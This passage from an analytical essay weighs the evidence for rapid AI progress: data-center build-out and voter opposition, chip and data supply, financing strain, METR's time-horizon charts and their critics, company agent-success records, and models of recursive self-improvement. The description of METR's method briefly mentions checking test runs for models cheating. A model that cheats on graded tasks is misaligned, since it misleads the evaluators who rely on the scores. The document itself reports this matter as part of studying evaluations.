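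Some sites are also going up faster than people expected. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that larger data centers take longer to build, citing Meta's Hyperion, then due in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice as many as today's largest site. It estimates that a gigawatt site usually takes about two years to build.

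Companies may now have more trouble getting permission to build data centers than getting electricity for them. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a site of up to 1.4 gigawatts, residents also removed the mayor and two commissioners who had backed it. The governor of Texas halted permits in September, then lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium until the state passes new laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Nexus Hubbard, a planned 6.4-gigawatt site meant mostly for Anthropic, is in Texas.

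Most of the ballot measures were in places where opponents had already organized, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. But in a national exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data center in their own community. Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to impose restrictions account for about 45% of planned American capacity. UBS estimated that about 30% of the capacity due in 2028 was at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

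If capacity additions grow 2.5 times a year, losing 30% of one year's additions would delay the industry by only about five months, and losing 45% would delay it by about eight. Restrictions would matter far more if they spread each year and lowered the growth rate, or if they affected the few very large sites that the biggest training runs need. Companies could also build in other states or abroad, though moving a large project takes time.

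### Chips and data

The chip industry is expanding quickly, but more slowly than at the start of the boom. The computing power of new AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The supply of fast memory and the factory capacity to package it with chips limited production in 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* page still described demand as exceeding supply.

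The leading developers have grown faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic and OpenAI probably used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip supply does.

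Data could become a tighter limit than chips for pretraining. Under the Chinchilla recipe, a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need about 800 trillion tokens. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The text might therefore be just enough, or it might already be running short.

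Developers can work around a shortage of text by training on the same text more than once, adding images and video, or having a model write new text, but a model may learn less from each substitute than from fresh human writing. Reinforcement learning needs less text because the model generates its own attempts, but it needs tasks that a computer can score reliably. These are easier to produce for programming and mathematics than for fields like management. A data shortage might therefore slow progress in some fields long before others, which would matter most if AI's abilities are patchy rather than general.

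### Money

Companies need money for all the other inputs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI estimated in May that the industry's capital spending would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of world economic output.

Suppose the leading developers already use most of the world's chips and still want to quadruple their computing power every year. Since a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, their spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029 and reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI concluded that this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.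 The argument for indefinite scaling therefore depends on another of the shared premises, that more capable AI will soon change the economy.

Progress would continue even if spending grew more slowly. If companies spent the same amount each year, they would still add to their existing chips, and each year's chips would be better. Researchers would also keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power.

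Customers have been paying for a growing part of the expansion. By Todd's count, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course for eightfold growth early in 2026. But in June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed capital spending at the largest cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter, which would leave them unable to cover construction from current income.

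Those companies have turned to lenders, which worries the Bank of England. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that uses the money to buy its chips. According to the Bank's figures, reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year, and their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank expects them to need even more financing in 2027.

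The Bank credited AI investment with supporting global growth and did not predict that the boom will end, but it was concerned that these commitments could come under strain if people came to expect less revenue from AI. A company that must keep borrowing to build cannot ignore investors' doubts for years, as one that builds out of its own profits can.

Investors became more doubtful in the fall. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% on November 5 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Reuters listed worries about financing, construction delays and the returns on AI spending. Shares fell sharply again on December 4, after Nvidia delayed a quarterly filing (The Straits Times, 2026, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*). National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two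 months, nearly 20% below the company's own target, largely because of a lukewarm response to its new GPT-6.2.

These falls are weak evidence about whether scaling makes models better. Nvidia delayed its filing because of failures in its internal controls, which have nothing to do with scaling laws. OpenAI's flat revenue might be a sign of weaker returns, but customers may have preferred a competitor. Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% on December 4, to a record high. The falls are stronger evidence about the inputs to scaling, because investors who lose money on AI shares may charge more for the next loan. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* named changes in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend, and both became more likely in November.

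### What AI researchers said in 2025

In a survey for a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Just over half of the 475 respondents were in North America and about two-thirds worked in academia, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Academics know less about unreleased models than researchers at AI companies do, but they also have less money at stake.

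The report's panel of 24 researchers said current systems were weak at long-term planning, learning continuously after training, remembering particular events, reasoning about causes and dealing with the physical world. Planning now looks much less like a fixed limit, because in 2026 agents did all the engineering in a six-day research project without human help. Memory and continuous learning remain problems. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep only its own notes. Robots still fail at most household tasks. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

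The year's advances therefore weaken some of the reasons for doubt without showing that the majority was wrong. Those respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI, not that it would produce remarkable mathematics, and AGI has not arrived under strict definitions. It is also unclear what they meant by "current approaches". Reasoning models already existed when the report came out, but developers have since changed how they train them. If AGI arrives through a mixture of larger models, more reinforcement learning and some new method for memory, both sides could claim to have been right. A better survey question would list the methods it covers and ask about particular abilities, such as working for a month at an ordinary office job.

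### Telling a stall from a pause

People announced the end of scaling after GPT-4.5 disappointed them, and again after GPT-5. Such announcements are premature because developers can't often make large jumps in computation. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 was a hundredfold increase in computation, which takes almost three years at a growth rate of five times a year. Six months without much progress, or one company's poor release, is about as likely when scaling is working as when it has stopped.

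The clearest sign that scaling was yielding less would come from inside the companies. Before an expensive training run, a developer can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results and predict how well the large model will do. If several developers' large models fell well short of such predictions, even after the developers had looked for mistakes and tried different data, returns would have weakened. Outsiders rarely see these curves, so they would have to look for scores rising more slowly at several companies while computing power kept growing. A reasonable threshold might be 18 months in which the best score on Epoch AI's index rose at less than half its recent pace. Outsiders would also need to check that the tests had not become too easy.

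The price of computing power would help to distinguish a shortage of inputs from failing returns. If larger models stopped being worth the money, companies would cancel orders and chip rents would fall, but if larger models were still worth it and chips or power ran short, rents would rise. Rents used to fall about 30% a year as chips improved, but Todd found that they had risen 30% over four months in early 2026. That is evidence against a collapse in returns at the time, though buyers can misjudge what computing power is worth.

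A financial crisis could make canceled orders harder to interpret, because companies also cancel when they cannot borrow. Its effect on the models would come late, since a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Developers will train the models of 2027 and 2028 largely in data centers that are already open or under construction, so if lenders or voters stopped new projects now, the slowdown might not appear in the models until 2029.

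## How fast are capabilities rising?

Scaling could keep working for decades and still improve AI too slowly to transform anything soon. Both camps therefore also assume that AI will surpass people at nearly all cognitive work within years rather than decades. As evidence, they most often cite a chart of the length of tasks AI can complete, made by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped start the campaign for a slowdown, and they presume that it has also persuaded many people that investments in AI will pay off.

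### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR (2025) proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result.
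2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. It gives the model tools, runs it six times on each task and checks for runs in which the model cheated.
4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
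5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α − β log₂ *t*))),

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. A stronger model has a higher α, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β), because 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39.

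For example, an invented model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 would have these chances:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 86% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 65% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 35% |
| 17 hours | 14% |

Its 50% horizon is just over two hours, but its 80% horizon is 26 minutes. The shorter figure is more relevant to someone who needs reliable work.

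The time horizon describes how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work on its own. AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

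The human times come from people new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who would need longer than someone who already knows the project. A task must also be a single, coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

### From doubling times to yearly growth

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. Small differences in the doubling time soon become large differences in the forecast:

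| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× | 11× |
| 4 months | 8× | 64× |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 102× |

METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025. It also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date, but an exponential fitted much better.

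Newer models improved faster. *METR Time Horizons* calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months from models released in 2024 and 2025. It also described one scenario in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026, but no such slowdown is visible yet.

METR had trouble keeping its tasks hard enough to measure the models. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May, when it added a preview of Claude Mythos to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

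### METR's November 2026 update

On November 20, METR published a new version with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A rough check gives a similar pace. Cotra noted that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Astra appeared about ten months later with a horizon of about 40 hours, which is three doublings, or one about every 3.3 months. The horizon has also passed the 24 hours that Cotra forecast in January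 for the end of the year.

The new long tasks have weaker human comparisons. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, describes the human completion times for these tasks as estimates. METR may use estimates partly because timing people is expensive. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and METR would also need to pay for failed attempts.

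METR also tested work that calls for judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

The gap probably exists because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction is good, so developers have far fewer scored attempts to train on.

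The zero result on designing tests is hard to interpret without a comparable rate for people, because many human proposals for new tests would also disappoint METR's staff. It also doesn't show how fast models are improving. They may be improving quickly but still fall short of the standard, or they may not be improving at all.

### Mathematics and other fields

The most dramatic evidence from outside software comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. The new pace is over 60 times the average for that period.

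Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI does not mostly find counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes reach by trying a huge number of cases.

But a list of solved problems leaves out the failures. Retraction Watch reported that on October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on fewer than one in ten. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day after finding a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

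Solving even a tenth of a large set of open problems is extraordinary, and it is good evidence that rapid progress extends beyond programming. It is only weak evidence of rapid progress in work that is hard to score, because proofs are among the easiest things to check.

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Sometimes the time a task takes people isn't a useful measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's work on understanding video, where the time people needed did little to predict whether AI would succeed. A later study found the same weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields, one can still compare models, but saying that AI can do "two-hour tasks" means little.

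### Whether equal steps on the chart are equal gains

Whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale. Earthquake magnitudes of 5, 6 and 7 are evenly spaced, but each step up means about 32 times as much energy released. Geologists can use either scale because they know what energy is and how to measure it. Nobody has found a comparable measure of AI capability, in which each additional unit is the same amount of improvement.

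AI's recent progress looks exponential when measured by how many hours the tasks it can complete would take a human, but fairly linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A critic can therefore argue that the exponential trend comes from the choice of measure rather than from AI itself.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis supports part of this objection. They estimated each model's ability directly from which tasks it solved, without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these estimates almost matched the points on METR's chart, which has a logarithmic vertical axis. Each doubling of the time horizon therefore corresponds to a roughly equal gain in ability, so exponential growth in hours means steady growth in ability.

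Treating hours as a direct measure of ability also leads to odd conclusions. It would mean that one new model, which raised the longest horizon from about five hours to 12 in February 2026, was a larger advance than all earlier AI research combined.

Falling error rates are one possible reason that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is growing exponentially. If an agent makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work, measured by how long the task would take a human, then halving that rate doubles the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. An agent that halved its error rate every 3.6 months would match METR's trend. After a year it could complete tasks about ten times as long, though few people would say its intelligence had grown that much.

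The best reply is that task length matters in itself. An employer who can give a model a week's work instead of an afternoon's has gained something, regardless of any change in the model's intelligence. The shared premise also concerns the point at which AI passes people, and when that happens doesn't depend on the scale used. Scores that only rank models correctly are enough to show that it has happened.

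Forecasting the date is harder, because extending the line means assuming that later doublings will be about as difficult as earlier ones. Nguyen and Fithian found that this was not true even of past doublings. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of time with a flexible curve, and made better predictions about tasks left out of the calculation. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

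They did not challenge the exponential trend, but they warned that longer tasks could contain another unusually flat or steep stretch, which a model that assumes a straight line would not reveal. A flat stretch beyond 40 hours would make AI's horizon jump without much improvement in ability, and a steep one would make the horizon stall while ability kept rising.

### Whether the tasks and human times are realistic

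In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's results have almost no bearing on whether AI will soon replace workers. METR's original tasks did not require cooperating or competing with anyone, single mistakes rarely carried a penalty, and the environment changed only when the agent acted. No model tested at the time succeeded at more than 30% of the tasks in the half that METR rated messier. Witkin also calculated that about a third of the tasks in the main collection had public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

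His strongest criticism is about the human times. The main collection had about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people METR's staff found through their professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most could not expect to win. In a sample of short tasks, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the outsiders.

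METR accepts much of this, including that its times are probably too long for experts. Its defenders reply that the trend still holds, because overstating every time tenfold doesn't change how fast the times double. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would delay each milestone by only about a year.

Witkin rejects this defense because the errors may differ between short and long tasks. Any professional needs about a minute for a one-minute task, but an expert might finish a supposed 40-hour task in four hours. He is right that this would flatten the trend. If the exaggeration grew evenly on the logarithmic scale, from nothing at one minute to tenfold at 40 hours, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would mean a true one of about 5.1 months, and the horizon would still grow about fivefold a year.

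*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) later tested some of these worries by reanalysing METR's data. It took account of failed human attempts, the small number of people per task and the tasks whose times METR had guessed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

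ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the times for long tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. Witkin suspects a bias in the opposite direction. METR could settle the question by releasing more data about who attempted which tasks, or by paying experts and newcomers to attempt the same long tasks.

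The criticism about messiness is more serious for the shared premise. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when a person judges the whole piece of work than when an automatic check does. Code that passes its tests may still be badly organized or hard for colleagues to maintain, and timing human experts more accurately would not fix that.

### What AI companies' own records show

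Companies that build AI can avoid some of these problems by recording how their agents do on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, gives such figures for tasks that its researchers delegate to agents. According to The Rundown AI, the estimated share that agents completed without anyone stepping in was:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
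|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rise is large for seven months, but OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks changed. Its researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate while the models were also improving.

The agents' results vary so much between kinds of work that a change in the mix of tasks could greatly alter their overall success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. If a fifth of the delegated tasks were checks and the rest were complex coding, the overall success rate would be 36%. If researchers then started to delegate equal numbers of each, it would rise to 52% without any improvement in the agents. The mix could also change in a way that hides improvement,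 because people who come to trust an agent may give it harder work. OpenAI could separate improvement in the agents from changes in the mix by giving its newest model the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared records from OpenAI and Google with what would be expected from METR's chart. He took the length of task at which each company's agents succeeded 80% of the time, called their horizon. METR had not measured every model, so he used the same models' scores on Epoch AI's index to estimate their horizons on METR's tasks. The estimate was 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's records and 41 times the horizon in Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshot by more, at 111 times the recorded horizon for OpenAI and 114 times for Google.

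Naam also made a comparison with the best model available from any company on September 1, which had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that the two companies' agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively.

Naam responds to three objections in an addendum. One is that Epoch AI's index may be a poor way to estimate a METR horizon. The conversion adds uncertainty, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to remove the gap. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, but not the smaller ones, which compare each company's models with their own estimated scores.

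The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. A researcher may ask an agent to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. If 15% of the delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Far fewer of METR's tasks are impossible, because METR designs them with a known way to succeed.

Differences in how people estimate time may explain even more of the gap. METR times outsiders, while a company may describe a task by how long its own researchers would need. If METR's comparison with its own engineers is typical, a task that takes an insider 12 minutes takes an outsider between one and three and a half hours. This would shrink Naam's gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to between twofold and sevenfold. His criticism and Witkin's therefore overlap, so counting both in full would overstate their combined effect.

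Naam's claim about growth is more important for the premise. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts, so the gap is widening. OpenAI's published percentages point the same way. If one draws METR's kind of curve through each month's two figures, treating the brackets as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the results are:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
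|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6× |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

METR's trend would predict a 3.8-fold increase over the same seven months. By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon in real work doubled about every five months, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

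The 80% figures are fragile because they come from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour, but the October figure is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. If agents nearly always fail at certain kinds of work, whatever the length, the 80% horizon would stay short until developers fixed those weaknesses.

### Which rapid gains are established

The practical importance of these disputes becomes clearer if one asks when AI could complete a task that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The dates below simply continue each trend from the fall of 2026:

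| Measure | Horizon now | Doubling time | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 40 hours | 3.6 months | mid-2028 |
| METR's tasks, 50% success, at the older pace | 40 hours | 7 months | early 2030 |
| OpenAI's delegated work, 50% success | 2.2 hours | 5 months | late 2030 |
| OpenAI's delegated work, 80% success | 16 minutes | 19 months | about 2046 |

In the table, the choice between 50% and 80% success can matter more than the choice between METR's benchmark and real work. Even OpenAI's records are consistent with AI completing year-long tasks within about four years at 50% success, but with that taking two decades at 80%. These figures are not forecasts, because the OpenAI rows use only two months of data and any trend could change. A shortage of chips might slow progress, or AI might speed up AI research.

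The success rate an AI needs depends on how much harm its failures do and how easily people can catch them. A mathematician can run an AI on a thousand problems and keep the proofs that pass a checker, so a 10% success rate is valuable. A hospital cannot discard its system's failures in the same way, because they affect patients. A 50% success rate may be more than enough when results are easy to check and mistakes do little harm, but even 80% may save little time if someone must inspect every result by hand.

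The evidence shows that AI is improving rapidly at software and mathematics that a computer can check. METR's trend on these tasks holds under reasonable corrections to the times humans take to complete them, and the mathematical problems AI has solved are evidence that doesn't depend on METR's scale. OpenAI's records make it likely that some of this improvement carries over to real research, but the amount is uncertain because how people delegate work to AI has also changed.

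There is strong evidence that AI will pass people within years on tasks with checkable answers. Both camps usually apply this prediction to nearly all cognitive work, but nobody has yet measured a trend for much of that work. The evidence does not establish comparable gains in judgment or in dependable work without supervision. It also does not establish that AI's intelligence is growing exponentially, because no one has a scale that could measure this.

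## Will AI research speed itself up?

If AI did more of the research that improves AI, its abilities could rise even faster than recent trends suggest. Both camps point to signs that this is happening, such as the amount of code that AI writes at AI companies. People use such signs to support three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- AI helps researchers. They finish some of their work sooner, or do more of it.
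- AI makes progress faster. New models improve on old ones more quickly than they would if people did the research without AI.
- The speed-up sustains itself. Each improvement in AI speeds up research enough that progress keeps accelerating, even if companies add no more people or chips.

A word processor helps engineers write reports, but it may do nothing to bring the next word processor to market sooner.

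People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for more than one of these claims. In a July note, two METR researchers (2026) pointed out that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself without people or for growth faster than exponential. A company can therefore announce recursive self-improvement when it has shown only that AI helps its staff.

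Rapid progress doesn't prove that a loop sustains itself either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a company can progress rapidly without such a loop, for example because its researchers were very productive to begin with. A self-sustaining loop can also start before anyone sees progress accelerate.

### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

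Most versions of the argument concern software, meaning the methods and data that developers use to train a model. Under a definition based on Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, software quality doubles when a developer needs half as much computation to train an equally capable model.

Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research makes software four times as good. If *r* is 0.5, it takes four times as much total research to make software twice as good.

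Now suppose that AI does all the research:

1. For software quality to double, total research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last.
2. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so they do research twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

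At *r* = 1.2 this factor is 0.89, and progress accelerates. At *r* = 0.7 it is 1.35, and progress fades. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go as follows:

| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 0.8 months | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 3 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 20 months | 27 years |
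| 0.4 | 17 months | 32 years | 9,000 years |

AI does all the research in the lower rows too, but each discovery makes the next one so much harder that the extra researchers cannot keep up. The mathematician I. J. Good was therefore too certain when he wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

The growth in the upper rows cannot continue forever. At *r* = 1.2, the model implies infinitely many doublings within about four and a half years, which is impossible, so *r* would have to fall eventually. The practical question is how much AI would improve before then.

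Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, suggested a starting value of about 1.2 but allowed for anything from 0.4 to 3.6. Those are the extremes in the table, so their range covers both a thousandfold improvement in 15 months and one that would take longer than recorded history. (In reality people would also keep working, and companies would keep buying chips.)

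Epoch AI sees reasons to revise the estimates both up and down. Some of the estimates are based on software quality tripling each year, but the newsletter's author now thinks it grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings a year instead of 1.6, so *r* would be about twice as high if researchers achieved it with the same effort.

But research effort may have contributed less to software progress than it seems. One study found that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Much of the measured progress in software may therefore have come from using a few good ideas in ever larger training runs, which AI systems doing research could not repeat without more chips. The author concluded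 that explosive growth was less likely than he had thought, though he still gave about a 15% chance that software would improve 100,000-fold in a year if AI took over the research.

### Computing power as a limit on research

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what it would mean if AI helped Anthropic's technical staff as much as working at four times their normal speed would. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much. He has also proposed a rough formula, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

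labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Labor includes work by people and AI, and compute is the computing power available for research. Four times the labor on the same chips gives about 2.1 times the progress (4^0.55). A hundred times the labor gives about 13 times the progress.

This limit can make an accelerating loop slow down. If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling software quality makes research only 1.46 (2^0.55) times as fast. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling then takes 1.22 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89 times. The loop would accelerate only if *r* were above about 1.8 (1/0.55).

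Better software might loosen the limit by making each experiment cheaper. But an OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI says many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers therefore have to keep testing ideas on models close in size to the newest ones, and those tests grow more expensive.

Greenblatt's formula assumes that extra labor always helps somewhat, however few chips there are. If labor and chips are complements, like left and right shoes, extra labor soon adds nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers: labor could easily replace computing power in the first, but the two were complements in the second, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models.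 Four companies over a decade provide too little data to settle which is right, and none of them had AI that could do much research.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion have never justified the growth it requires. Sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim, he writes, so it needs more than a plausible story about machines that design machines. He gives several reasons to expect the growth to slow down:

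- Good ideas become harder to find.
- One slow part of a process can hold back the rest, however fast the other parts become.
- Physical limits, such as the supply of energy, eventually constrain every kind of growth.
- Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

He supports the first of these with research on computer chips by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show that a feedback loop would fade. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. That gives an *r* of roughly 5. If better chips had supplied the research effort in proportion to their quality,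 progress would have accelerated sharply, even though each doubling was harder than the last.

Engineers, rather than chips, supplied the research effort, with help from better factories and from advances in other fields that the count of researchers leaves out. AI software may also have a much lower *r* than chips. The example shows only that diminishing returns must outweigh the growth in AI's research effort to stop AI research from speeding itself up, and Thorstad does not show that they do.

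His point about steady gains from exponential growth is partly a dispute about which units to measure progress in. The loop in the table needs only more AI researchers, not more intelligent ones, and doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many. But a thousand copies of a mediocre researcher may never find what one excellent researcher would. If research depends on a few excellent ideas, doubling the number of copies does not double the effective research effort, and the loop is weaker than the table implies.

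The objection about bottlenecks has held up best, since chips, data or human judgment could each slow research. Physical limits will certainly stop growth eventually, but AI could far surpass people first. Thorstad's demand for evidence was also fair, because most of the argument for a self-sustaining loop was theoretical when he wrote. Companies have since started to measure parts of the loop.

### Whether the loop sustains itself today

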